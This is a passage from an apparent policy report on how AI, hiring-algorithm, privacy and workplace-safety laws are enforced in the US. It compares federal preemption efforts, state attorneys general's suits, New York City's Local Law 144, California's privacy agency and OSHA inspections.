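Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. The president can't preempt state law alone, so Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, works indirectly. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denies some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

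The order also enlisted two agencies. It told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to look into a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026). A week later, 23 attorneys general, two of them Republicans, told the FCC that it had no authority to displace state AI laws. On July 1, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are preempted to the extent they conflict with a federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The FTC's theory looks especially weak against the frontier laws, because no federal statute sets safety duties for frontier developers that a state law could contradict.

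No court has settled the matter. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but before any judge ruled, Colorado replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices. The suits may have contributed to the replacement, although Colorado politicians had wanted changes since the act passed. California's attorney general still doesn't know whether the federal government will try to block SB 53 in court, or on what grounds.

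Congress has the clearest power to act but has so far declined to use it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

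The FRONTIER Act would also preserve generally applicable state law and protections for minors. California's suit over Hugging Face and the chatbot suits rest on such laws, so they would probably survive. This would be an odd outcome for the industry, because the Act would override the more precise state laws and leave the vaguer ones in force.

Trahan has since moved closer to the states' position. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her November outline would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but their 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

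### The case for one federal enforcer

Companies mainly argue for consistent rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, cites laws that require websites to verify users' ages while limiting the data they may collect to do it. He adds that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but almost all of that is tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the association assumed.

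The argument is weaker for frontier safety. The laws cover perhaps ten rich companies, and New York and Illinois largely copied California. A developer can mostly satisfy all three by following the strictest rule on each point. One set of rules can also have many enforcers. Under the federal children's privacy law, the FTC writes the rules and states can sue, but a state can't bring a new case under that law against a company while the FTC is suing it. In their letter, the attorneys general ask for a similar right to enforce federal AI rules.

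Expertise is a better argument for a single enforcer. California requested money for eight posts to enforce SB 53, and New York and Illinois will be looking for similar people. One national office could employ them together and see every developer's records. But no federal body with power to impose penalties, including the FTC, is such an office today. Preempting the states before one exists would leave enforcement to people who also lack the expertise.

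The strongest objection to state enforcement is that one state's action can affect the whole country. If the Florida judge granted Uthmeier's request, people in Ohio would wait longer for new models because of an official they never voted for. Governors from both parties seem to accept part of this objection. In November the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government oversee risks of national and international scope, while states govern how AI is used in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. That division would leave frontier safety to the federal government, which has yet to take up the job. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, argued that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and opposed even a temporary ban on state laws, although he also wants the federal government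 to handle catastrophic risks.

### The case for many

Having several enforcers protects the public if one of them is inactive or too close to the industry. Unlike Florida, California has a strong financial reason to go easy on its AI companies. This protection can also work within one party, since Uthmeier, a Republican, is suing a company in an industry that a Republican president wants to leave alone.

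Enforcement offices don't decide independently which breaches to pursue. They read the same news, borrow one another's complaints and have all sued the same company. If ten offices did decide independently, and each had a 10 percent chance of pursuing a given breach, the chance that at least one would act would be about 65 percent. But ten offices that wait for headlines are barely more likely than one to act on a skipped safety test that nobody outside the developer knows about.

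A lenient attorney general can't stop a strict one from suing, so the strictest office effectively sets national policy. Having more enforcers is useful insurance if the main danger is that nobody will act, but it also makes it more likely that one of them will obtain a badly designed order.

Joining together also lets states pool staff. The best-known precedent is the states' suits against tobacco companies. Mississippi sued in 1994, others followed, and in 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed with 46 states to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years and restrict their marketing, which no single state could have won. The AI suits have begun the same way, with one state going first and others reusing its work. But states can pool lawyers more easily than engineers. If Nebraska pays for an expensive study of OpenAI's test environments, Idaho benefits without paying, so each state has a reason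 to wait for another to commission it.

### Duplicated penalties and conflicting orders

Eleven suits don't necessarily punish the same thing eleven times. If a misleading advertisement reached people in Iowa and Kansas, each state can penalize the deception of its own residents. The overlap is more serious when states object to a single act, such as running a test in a weak environment in San Francisco. It is clearest when states seek a company's profits, because the company can surrender the same dollar only once. The first state to win has the best chance of collecting it, which encourages states to race one another.

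Duplicate penalties would improve deterrence under the frontier laws. A developer that saves $5 million by skipping a promised test faces at most $1 million in California for that violation. Adding first violations in New York and Illinois brings the total to $3 million, still too little to deter the developer even if all three states were certain to win. Deterrence would require six states with the same cap. General consumer law doesn't limit the total in this way, since penalties multiply with the number of users, so duplicate penalties there carry a real risk of excessive punishment. Judges can reduce that risk by taking earlier penalties into account, because the amounts in these statutes are usually maximums.

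Court orders are harder to reconcile than fines. OpenAI could block minors in Florida and serve them in Georgia, much as it once blocked ChatGPT only in Italy, but it can't train a model one way for Florida and another for California. Uthmeier wants outside approval before development, the October suits would require proof of alignment for self-improving models, and Bonta wants better monitoring and test environments. A developer could in principle meet all three demands, but it would have to satisfy several judges, who may disagree about whether it had complied.

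Some demands could conflict. One judge might order OpenAI to delete minors' conversations, while another orders it to keep and review them to detect users in danger, or to preserve them as evidence. The attorneys general could avoid this by negotiating a joint order, but any of them could refuse to accept it. Florida and New Mexico have refused to join an $18 billion settlement with Meta over child safety, according to Hindustan Times. Meta could therefore pay a large sum and still face conflicting orders from those two states. Such refusals could also prevent a company from settling for too little.

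### Elections and famous defendants

The eight states sued twenty days before the midterm elections, so it is easy to suspect a political motive. In one exit poll, 56 percent of respondents called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A suit against the maker of ChatGPT for endangering children is also easier to explain at a press conference than a suit against a less famous developer over missing test logs.

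But choosing OpenAI doesn't prove that the attorneys general wanted publicity. An appointed official with no interest in politics might well have started there too, because ChatGPT has a huge number of users, families were already suing over deaths, and OpenAI had disclosed more losses of control than its rivals. The kinds of harm the offices chose are better evidence of distortion. Ten of the eleven suits are mainly about chatbots and their users, and the demands about frontier models look like additions to them. Voters can reward an attorney general for protecting children they can picture, but they rarely notice when a catastrophe has been prevented.

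Elections also decide who finishes the cases. Democrats won the attorney general's office from Republicans in Iowa, Kansas and Texas in November, weeks after all three states sued OpenAI. The new attorneys general can continue the suits, settle them or drop them. Consumer cases often survive a change of party, and these suits have support from both parties. Still, a large company facing a suit that may take years has a reason to delay until it sees who wins the next election.

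## New York City's hiring-algorithm law and enforcement that waits for complaints

The attorneys general who sued OpenAI could start from events that had already made the news, but breaches of New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates software that screens job applicants, usually go unnoticed. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, mostly by waiting for complaints. Researchers and state auditors have since examined the results.

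### Three duties and a daily penalty

The law covers employers in the city that use an "automated employment decision tool", such as a program that scores résumés. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city enacted the law in late 2021, but the department delayed it twice while writing the rules.

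An employer using such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. The employer must give this notice ten business days before using the tool, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool passes 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women to the next stage, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 has complied with it, though the figure could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination.

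The penalty is $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, as does failure to meet each of three notice duties, and there is no overall cap. At $1,500 a day, one continuing violation costs $547,500 a year. After two years, an employer could owe more than the $1 million a frontier developer faces in California for breaking its safety framework once. *Null Compliance* notes that the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting, so the maximum is unclear. Applicants cannot sue under the law.

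### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

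Suppose two companies use the same résumé scorer. One gives the score 40 percent of the weight, and experience and a recruiter's rating 30 percent each, so the law applies because the score counts most. The other gives the score 30 percent and the recruiter's rating 40 percent, so the law doesn't apply. An applicant can't see the weights, and recruiters may not follow them.

Five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance*. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some of the more than 370 employers without an audit report may not have used a covered tool, and others may have sent their notices by email, which the law allows. Others may well have broken the law, because they had withheld a finished audit, were using a tool while still looking for an auditor, or didn't know the law existed. Outsiders can't tell these cases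 apart, so they can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a problem the researchers call "null compliance."

Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most tools may treat groups fairly evenly, but employers also decide whether to publish their audits. They have more reason to withhold worse results, because publishing a ratio of 0.6, for example, risks a discrimination suit, while withholding it risks a fine only if the department discovers the breach.

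Later searches found more audits. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) cites a crowdsourced count of 25 companies that had posted reports by September 2024, two of which had since removed them. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 reports covering 116 bias audits. These searches used different methods, so their counts don't show how fast compliance grew.

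### One breach found by the department, 17 possible ones by auditors

In December 2025 the office of New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, the law's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper reports that the auditors called the enforcement system "ineffective".

The department had received almost no complaints. In September 2024 a spokesperson told Columbia News Service that there had been none. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports two complaints over the two years, though this compliance website is not an ideal source. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) says only that there were "very few".

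The auditors tested one possible explanation by calling 311, the city's general information and complaints line. Three-quarters of their test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. They write for DCI, a consultancy that would gain from stricter enforcement because it sells bias audits.

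Misrouting explains little of the low number of complaints. If real callers got through at the same rate as the auditors, the two complaints received mean that only about eight people tried to complain in two years, in a city of more than eight million.

The auditors also repeated some of the department's checks. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach. In the same sample, the auditors identified at least 17 potential breaches, involving the quality, data and methods of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, and public posting. None has been proved, and several may concern the same company. But even if half were not breaches, the department would have missed most of the rest.

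The choice of sample makes this worse, because the department took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with posted audits. It therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply, and missed any that used a covered tool but posted nothing.

A lack of expertise doesn't fully explain the missed breaches. The department had an arrangement for the city's Office of Technology and Innovation to help it evaluate tools, but seldom used it. According to DLA Piper, the department's reviewers didn't use its own enforcement workbook either. States that divide frontier AI enforcement between offices could face the same problem, since access to another office's engineers helps only if the lawyers consult them.

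Accounts differ on whether the department could have acted without waiting for complaints. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives it no proactive investigative powers, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement. The auditors seem to be right at least about public documents, since the department reviewed the 32 companies based on published research rather than complaints. Getting an employer's internal records is harder. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) says the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas, but discusses that power mainly in connection with consumer protection law.

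### Why applicants don't complain

Enforcement that relies on complaints works best when victims can recognize a violation. A delivery worker can check a payment against the hours worked and the legal minimum. But a rejected job applicant usually learns only of the rejection, as the journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service, and can't tell whether a program or a person made the decision.

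The notice is supposed to solve this problem, but an employer that ignores the law won't send one, so the applicant loses their best chance of finding out. Compliance doesn't help much either. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which covers the same study as *Null Compliance*, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

Few complaints lead to few cases, and employers' lawyers can see how few there are. If they advise clients that a fine is unlikely, fewer employers will pay for audits and fewer applicants will receive notices. A larger fine changes little when the chance of detection is near zero, as with the silent breaches in the earlier example of a small office. The department may also mistake a lack of complaints for compliance. It told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread breaches, but an office that mostly waits for complaints would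 see little evidence even if breaches were common.

The evidence is strong that applicants rarely complain, but weaker that employers ignored the law as a result. The students found few audits, but they looked only five months after the law took effect, when employers had hardly had time to learn how the department would enforce it. Many employers may have decided from the start that the law didn't cover them, or may never have heard of it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know which employers used covered tools, but the law lets employers keep that to themselves.

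### What the department has changed

The department accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations and part of another, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more training and more use of the city's technologists. It also agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding breaches without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully all the potential breaches the auditors had identified.

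The department cited limited resources, which is fair because its roughly 450 staff also handle matters such as wages, subscriptions and hidden fees. But the changes it accepted mostly improve what happens after somebody complains. Even if all those hypothetical callers had got through, the department would have received only eight complaints in two years.

The department's resources have since grown. WilmerHale reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani plans to add 71 posts. In September 2026 Commissioner Sam Levine, formerly the FTC's head of consumer protection, announced a research and analytics division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million. The division is almost as large as the European AI Office's safety unit, although it serves the whole department. A lack of technical staff is now a much weaker reason for the department not to look for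 breaches of Local Law 144.

The department's largest result in 2026 came from a different law. In September it announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, which included $115 million for more than 260,000 workers who had allegedly been underpaid, paid late or not paid at all. DoorDash must also set up a system that lets workers send details of their trips directly to the analytics division, which can then look for violations and could find patterns that no single worker would notice. Job applicants have no comparable records to send. WilmerHale describes employers' duties under Local Law 144 but cites no case.

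The department has also issued a policy statement warning companies about algorithms that harm consumers or workers, and in October it proposed a rule that companies can't escape liability under consumer protection law by blaming their technology. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. None of these steps by itself shows the department which employers use the tools.

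Private suits might help enforce Local Law 144. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) describes a proposed city law, the POWER Act, that would let individuals, workers and small businesses sue over unfair or otherwise unlawful practices, and nonprofits could sue on behalf of the public. If the act covered breaches of Local Law 144, nonprofits would probably be more useful plaintiffs than individual applicants, because they can compare hundreds of employers while an applicant knows only about their own rejection.

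A simpler remedy would be to require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses an automated hiring tool and, if it thinks the law doesn't apply, to explain why. These declarations would be similar to the disclosure statements in New York State's frontier AI law. An employer that didn't file would be in breach, and there would be a written record if one lied. Illinois's draft regulations on AI in employment contain another useful rule. National Law Review reports that they would require employers to keep notices and related records for four years, so evidence would still exist if an investigation started late.

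### Frontier developers have fewer places to hide

It is much easier to tell which companies the frontier AI laws cover, because the thresholds are numerical and few companies meet them. If a covered company publishes no safety framework, officials can reasonably presume a breach without waiting for a complaint.

But null compliance also arises when a developer decides whether one of its own promises applies, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. The missing safeguards didn't by themselves prove a breach, just as a missing notice doesn't prove one in New York City. A lack of incident reports doesn't prove a breach either, since the developer may have had no incidents or may have failed to notice or report them.

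Frontier developers also have employees who know far more than a job applicant does. The engineers who were supposed to run the cyberattack test would know it had been skipped, and one of them could tell the attorney general.

Reporting is riskier for employees, however, than for rejected applicants, who have little to lose by complaining. An engineer may lose a job, and managers could easily guess who had reported if only six people knew about the test. Gaps in state whistleblower protections add to the risk. Employees may also share their managers' view that the test is pointless, in which case they would be unlikely to report that the company had skipped it.

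New York City's experience is also a reason not to rely too heavily on insiders. Recruiters and human resources staff know which tools their employers use and often how much weight those tools are given. They could have complained to the department, yet it received almost no complaints from anyone. They probably had less reason to come forward than an engineer worried about a catastrophe, and many may not have known about the law, but having informed employees doesn't guarantee reports.

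Enforcers of the frontier laws could test their own reporting channels, as the Comptroller's auditors did. A few trial reports would show whether a message from a worried engineer reaches a lawyer who understands it. If the California attorney general's first annual summary of employees' reports includes very few reports, the office could subpoena test records from two or three developers before concluding that they had kept their promises.

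## California's privacy law before and after a second enforcer

California's privacy law allows a rough comparison between having one enforcer and having two, which New York City's hiring law doesn't because it has only ever had one. At first, only the attorney general could enforce the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), and firms had 30 days to fix a violation without penalty. Voters then created a dedicated privacy agency as a second enforcer and ended the automatic cure period.

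The CCPA lets people tell a business to stop selling their personal information or sharing it for targeted advertising. Most of the cases concern firms that made opting out difficult or ignored opt-out requests.

### Letters before lawsuits

The law took effect in January 2020, and the attorney general began sending notices on July 1, the first day of enforcement, according to Reflectiz's *CCPA Enforcement Case Examples*, a copy of the office's page. Under the original text, which Spirion's *Attorney General Opinions* reproduces, a firm broke the law only if it failed to fix an alleged violation within 30 days of a notice. The attorney general could then sue for up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 for an intentional one. The California Senate's *Senate Bill No. 561* (2019) would have removed the 30-day period before it applied, but did not become law.

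Holland & Knight's *California Attorney General Previews Enforcement Strategy* (2021) reports that 75 percent of the firms that received a notice from the attorney general's office in the first year came into compliance within 30 days. The rest were still within their 30 days or under investigation, so the final share may have been higher. According to Kelley Drye's *CCPA Update*, the firm fixed the problem and paid no penalty in each example the office made public. The first penalty came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million.

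### An agency that can fine firms itself

In November 2020, voters approved Proposition 24, which created the California Privacy Protection Agency, now called CalPrivacy. The automatic cure period ended on January 1, 2023, and since then the agency has been able to decide whether to allow time for a fix, as Inside Privacy's *California's Office of the Attorney General Posts 13 New CCPA Investigations* (2022) explains. The agency could start enforcing the measure's new provisions in July 2023.

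CalPrivacy's staff investigate firms, and its board can fine them without going to court, while the attorney general still has to sue. The agency can also write regulations and conduct audits. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.199.90*, the maximum penalties remain $2,500 and $7,500 before adjustment for inflation, but the higher one now also applies to violations involving minors' data.

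Two rules prevent double penalties. If the attorney general asks, the agency must pause its case and can resume only if the attorney general decides not to proceed. Once the agency has issued a decision about a firm, the attorney general can't sue that firm over the same violation. The attorney general therefore has first choice of cases until the agency decides them.

The agency began with $5 million a year, according to Noone in *Profiles in Government*. Red Clover Advisors' *CalPrivacy's 2025 Annual Report* says its staff grew from 40 to 54 in 2025. Chitambira (2026), in *Administrative & Budget Update*, puts its 2026–27 budget at about $19.7 million, with nine new posts. That budget is about nine times what California's Department of Justice requested to enforce SB 53. It also pays for work such as writing rules, so it can't be compared directly with the cost of the attorney general's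 privacy cases.

### Nineteen cases under the same law

The attorney general had brought nine public actions under the CCPA by the end of November 2026. Hunton's *California AG Announces $1.8 Million Settlement with Lyft for CCPA Violations* (2026) counts the Lyft action as the ninth, and the California Attorney General's *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) describes most of the earlier ones.

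| Attorney general's target | Alleged conduct | Penalty | Main corrective terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora (2022) | Hid data sales, ignored browser opt-outs | $1.2 million | Two-year opt-out program, annual reports |
| DoorDash (2024) | Sold customers' data without notice | $375,000 | Annual reports |
| Tilting Point (2024) | Collected children's data without parents' consent | $500,000 | Neutral age checks |
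| Healthline (2025) | Shared data suggesting illnesses | $1.55 million | Working opt-outs, limits on sharing health data |
| Sling TV (2025) | Confusing opt-out | $530,000 | Simpler opt-out, children's profiles |
| Jam City (2025) | No proper opt-out in 21 game apps | $1.4 million | Opt-outs in apps, consent for ages 13–15 |
| Disney (2026) | Opt-outs didn't cover all devices | $2.75 million | Compliance reports at 60-day checkpoints |
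| General Motors (2026) | Secretly sold driving data | $12.75 million | Five-year ban on sales to data brokers, deletion of data |
| Lyft (2026) | No opt-out inside its app | $1.8 million | Opt-out inside the app |

CalPrivacy has brought ten enforcement actions, all since March 2025. CalPrivacy (2026) lists most of the earlier fines, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *Takeaways From CalPrivacy's Four November Opt-Out Actions (And Minnesota's First)* (2026) describes the latest four actions.

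| CalPrivacy's target | Alleged conduct | Fine | Main corrective terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda (2025) | Demanded unnecessary data for opt-outs | $632,500 | Simpler process, staff training |
| Todd Snyder (2025) | Opt-out broken for 40 days, demanded ID | $345,178 | Working opt-out, staff training |
| Tractor Supply (2025) | Poor notices, ineffective opt-out | $1.35 million | Tracker scans, yearly certification |
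| PlayOn Sports (2026) | Inadequate opt-out methods | $1.1 million | Monitoring, staff training |
| Ford (2026) | Unnecessary steps to opt out | $375,703 | Simpler opt-out |
| LocateSmarter (2026) | Demanded part of Social Security numbers | $116,490 | Changed opt-out process |
| FedEx (2026) | Denied sharing data, ignored browser opt-outs | $2.975 million | Three years of quarterly scans and tests |
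| Hertz (2026) | Ignored browser opt-outs for a time | $1.55 million | Quarterly tests |
| Filson (2026) | All three opt-out methods failed | $217,987 | No sharing with ad companies until it certifies compliance |
| Polaris (2026) | "Decline All" button didn't stop sharing | $910,986 | Simpler opt-out |

These two sets of cases look similar. The agency and the attorney general both pursued well-known companies and smaller firms, and most cases were about opt-outs. The agency's median fine was about $770,000, compared with $1.4 million for the attorney general. Filson paid less because it showed it couldn't afford a multimillion-dollar fine, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026).

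The clearest exception is the General Motors case, which accounts for more than half of the attorney general's total. According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), four district attorneys joined the case and CalPrivacy supported it. The company reportedly made about $20 million nationwide by selling drivers' data. If 12 percent of that came from California, matching the state's share of the US population, the company earned about $2.4 million there, and the penalty was roughly five times the gain. A company that anticipated such a penalty would still expect to profit if its chance of being caught was below about one in five.

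The maximum per violation does little to limit these amounts. Benesch's *California Keeps Its Foot On The Gas* (2026) reports that the agency counted at least five violations each time someone who had opted out visited Polaris's website. At $2,500 each, 73 visits would justify the whole fine. SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation is far higher, but a frontier developer that breaks its framework may commit only one violation.

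### Where the routine cases came from

Most of the agency's routine cases came under a different law, the Delete Act. It requires data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, to register with CalPrivacy every year. By November 2026 the agency had brought 17 actions against brokers, including LocateSmarter, which had broken both laws.

Registration cases need little investigation because the agency can simply check whether a broker is on the register. The fine is also easy to calculate. *Default Decision & Order* (2025), from the CPPA (now CalPrivacy), set National Public Data's fine at $200 a day for 230 days, or $46,000. Wyrick Robbins' *CalPrivacy's Latest Data Broker Crackdown* (2026) reports fines of $45,000 for Datamasters, a small marketing firm, and $62,600 for the global data company S&P Global. Such similar fines are simple to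 administer, but they matter far less to a large company.

CalPrivacy therefore brought both more cases and more routine ones. But the attorney general had been checking many firms all along, through letters and "sweeps" that examine a group of companies for the same problem, while seeking penalties from only some of them. The Sephora, Sling TV, Disney and Lyft cases all grew out of sweeps. In January 2026 the office wrote to retailers, grocers and hotels about using personal data to set individual prices.

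The agency also has its own technical staff. Two research technologists helped its lawyers with the Hertz and Filson cases. In 2026 its new Audits Division began its first examination, which covers gig-work platforms, according to *CPPA Board to Weigh Data Broker Fee Adjustments* (2026) by the compliance company Captain Compliance. If regular audits follow, the agency will be able to find breaches that browser tests can't reveal.

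### Why a cure period makes waiting cheap

Suppose honoring opt-outs costs a retailer $100,000 a year in lost advertising income, and an enforcer has a 10 percent chance of noticing a violation in any given year. With a penalty of $1.4 million, the expected penalty is $140,000 a year, so the retailer complies. With an automatic cure period, it can wait for a violation notice, fix its website within 30 days and pay nothing, so a larger fine wouldn't change its decision. The notice would take about ten years to arrive on average, and by then the retailer would have kept about $1 million in advertising income.

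The attorney general's office warned on its web page that a cure "may require more than just starting to comply with the law", but it sometimes accepted compliance alone. JD Supra's *Worth the Wait* describes a data broker that had sold personal information without an opt-out link and cured the breach by adding one. The link might not help people whose information the broker had already sold.

The data broker Accurate Append, by contrast, had no cure period. It registered only after the agency contacted it and still paid $55,400, according to CPPA's *Washington Data Broker Agrees to Pay Fine for Failing to Register* (2025). If it had been able to cure the breach, it would have paid nothing for waiting.

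The strongest argument for cure periods is that firms comply sooner. Most firms that received the early notices changed their practices within a month. Sling TV settled 21 months after the attorney general announced the sweep that led to its case, and Lyft settled after 19 months. Firms may fix their websites before they settle, but a possible penalty also gives them a reason to dispute what the law requires.

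Punishing firms that have already made repairs can also weaken the incentive to fix violations early. JD Supra's *CalPrivacy Fines PlayOn Sports $1.1M for CCPA Opt-Out and Notice Violations* (2026) reports that PlayOn paid $1.1 million even though it had begun substantial repairs before it learned of the agency's investigation. A firm that discovers its own violation needs to know that fixing it early will reduce the fine. The CCPA lets courts consider good-faith cooperation when they set a penalty, which preserves some of that incentive while still penalizing the violation.

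An enforcer can also make it riskier to delay compliance by starting the period for fixing a violation earlier. ZwillGen, a law firm, describes a case in which the attorney general counted the 30 days from an advocacy group's published report on a company's faulty opt-out link. Companies therefore couldn't safely wait for an official letter before responding to public criticism.

Someone still has to check that a company has fixed its violations. Polaris told Minnesota's attorney general that it had fixed the problems listed in a November 2025 warning letter, but later tests found continuing errors. An enforcer can check a repaired website with a browser and some skill, but would need subpoenas and engineers to check whether a frontier developer had fixed its cyberattack tests.

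### Sixty days to cure under Texas's AI law

Texas adopted a longer cure period in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate, impair constitutional rights or incite harmful or criminal acts, according to Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). Only the state attorney general can enforce it. According to Morgan Lewis' *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State-Level AI Governance* (2025), the attorney general's office must set up an online complaint channel and must give a company written notice and 60 days to cure the alleged violation before taking action.

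Texas requires more proof of a cure than California originally did, since the firm must send documents explaining how it cured the violation. Latham & Watkins' *Texas Signs Responsible AI Governance Act Into Law* lists penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation left uncured, and the same for breaking a written promise about the cure. A violation that a court considers uncurable carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000, and a continuing violation up to $40,000 a day. A firm that waits for a violation notice before complying therefore takes some risk, because a court may later decide that the violation was uncurable.

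The cure period fits poorly with a ban on intentional conduct. Extra time makes more sense for a company that misconfigured its software or misunderstood a new rule than for one that set out to discriminate. Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) reports that the law also gives companies a defense if they find violations through their own testing. That defense rewards companies for looking for problems, while the cure period helps companies whether or not they looked.

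No enforcement action under the act was publicly known by early December 2026. Companies may be obeying it, curing violations privately or escaping notice, and outsiders can't tell which. Texas sued OpenAI in October under its deceptive practices law, which didn't require it to give the company 60 days to cure.

### What else changed in California

California's record doesn't show the separate effect of adding an agency, because the automatic cure period ended only six months before the agency could enforce the new provisions. The California attorney general went from one public action before 2023 to eight afterward, and the end of the cure period alone could explain that increase. New duties also took effect in 2023, including limits on keeping and reusing data, which General Motors allegedly violated. Colorado and Connecticut ended their mandatory cure periods around the start of 2025 without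 creating a privacy agency, so comparing their records with California's might help separate the effect of ending the cure period from that of adding an agency.

Counting cases also doesn't show how many firms comply. Sephora's penalty in 2022 was partly for ignoring browser signals that tell websites not to sell a visitor's data. Four years later the agency penalized FedEx, Hertz, Filson and Polaris over the same kind of signal. The Sephora case didn't deter every firm, but it may have persuaded many others to comply. To find out, researchers would have needed to test a random sample of websites before and after each change.

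The number of firms matters too. CalPrivacy can choose among thousands of businesses and more than 600 registered data brokers, and it can often detect violations from outside. The disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require from frontier developers are similarly easy to check. But there are only about ten such developers, so enforcers in those states would soon run out of easy cases and be left with promises that only engineers can verify.

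## Workplace safety inspections and press releases

The effects of enforcement are easier to measure in American workplace safety than in California privacy law. For years, safety regulators chose some workplaces for inspection by lottery and used a fixed cutoff to decide which violators to name in press releases. Economists used the lottery to estimate how an inspection changes the inspected workplace (specific deterrence), and the cutoff to estimate how publicity changes other workplaces (general deterrence).

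The federal regulator is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), though 21 states, including California, run their own agencies. Inspectors walk through a workplace, cite hazards such as missing guardrails, and usually fine the employer a few weeks later.

### Random inspections in California

Inspectors often go where somebody has just complained or been hurt. Those workplaces tend to be more dangerous than others, so comparing them with uninspected workplaces can make inspections look harmful. Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit can make inspections look more effective than they are, because a better year usually follows an unusually bad one whether or not an inspector comes.

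California's agency, Cal/OSHA, avoided both problems between 1996 and 2006 by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that the agency could have inspected but didn't. The workplaces in each pair were in the same industry and region and had a similar number of employees.

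The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, which can make it look as if an inspection caused injuries. Levine (2012) gives an example in congressional testimony about the study. After OSHA fined a few large companies millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

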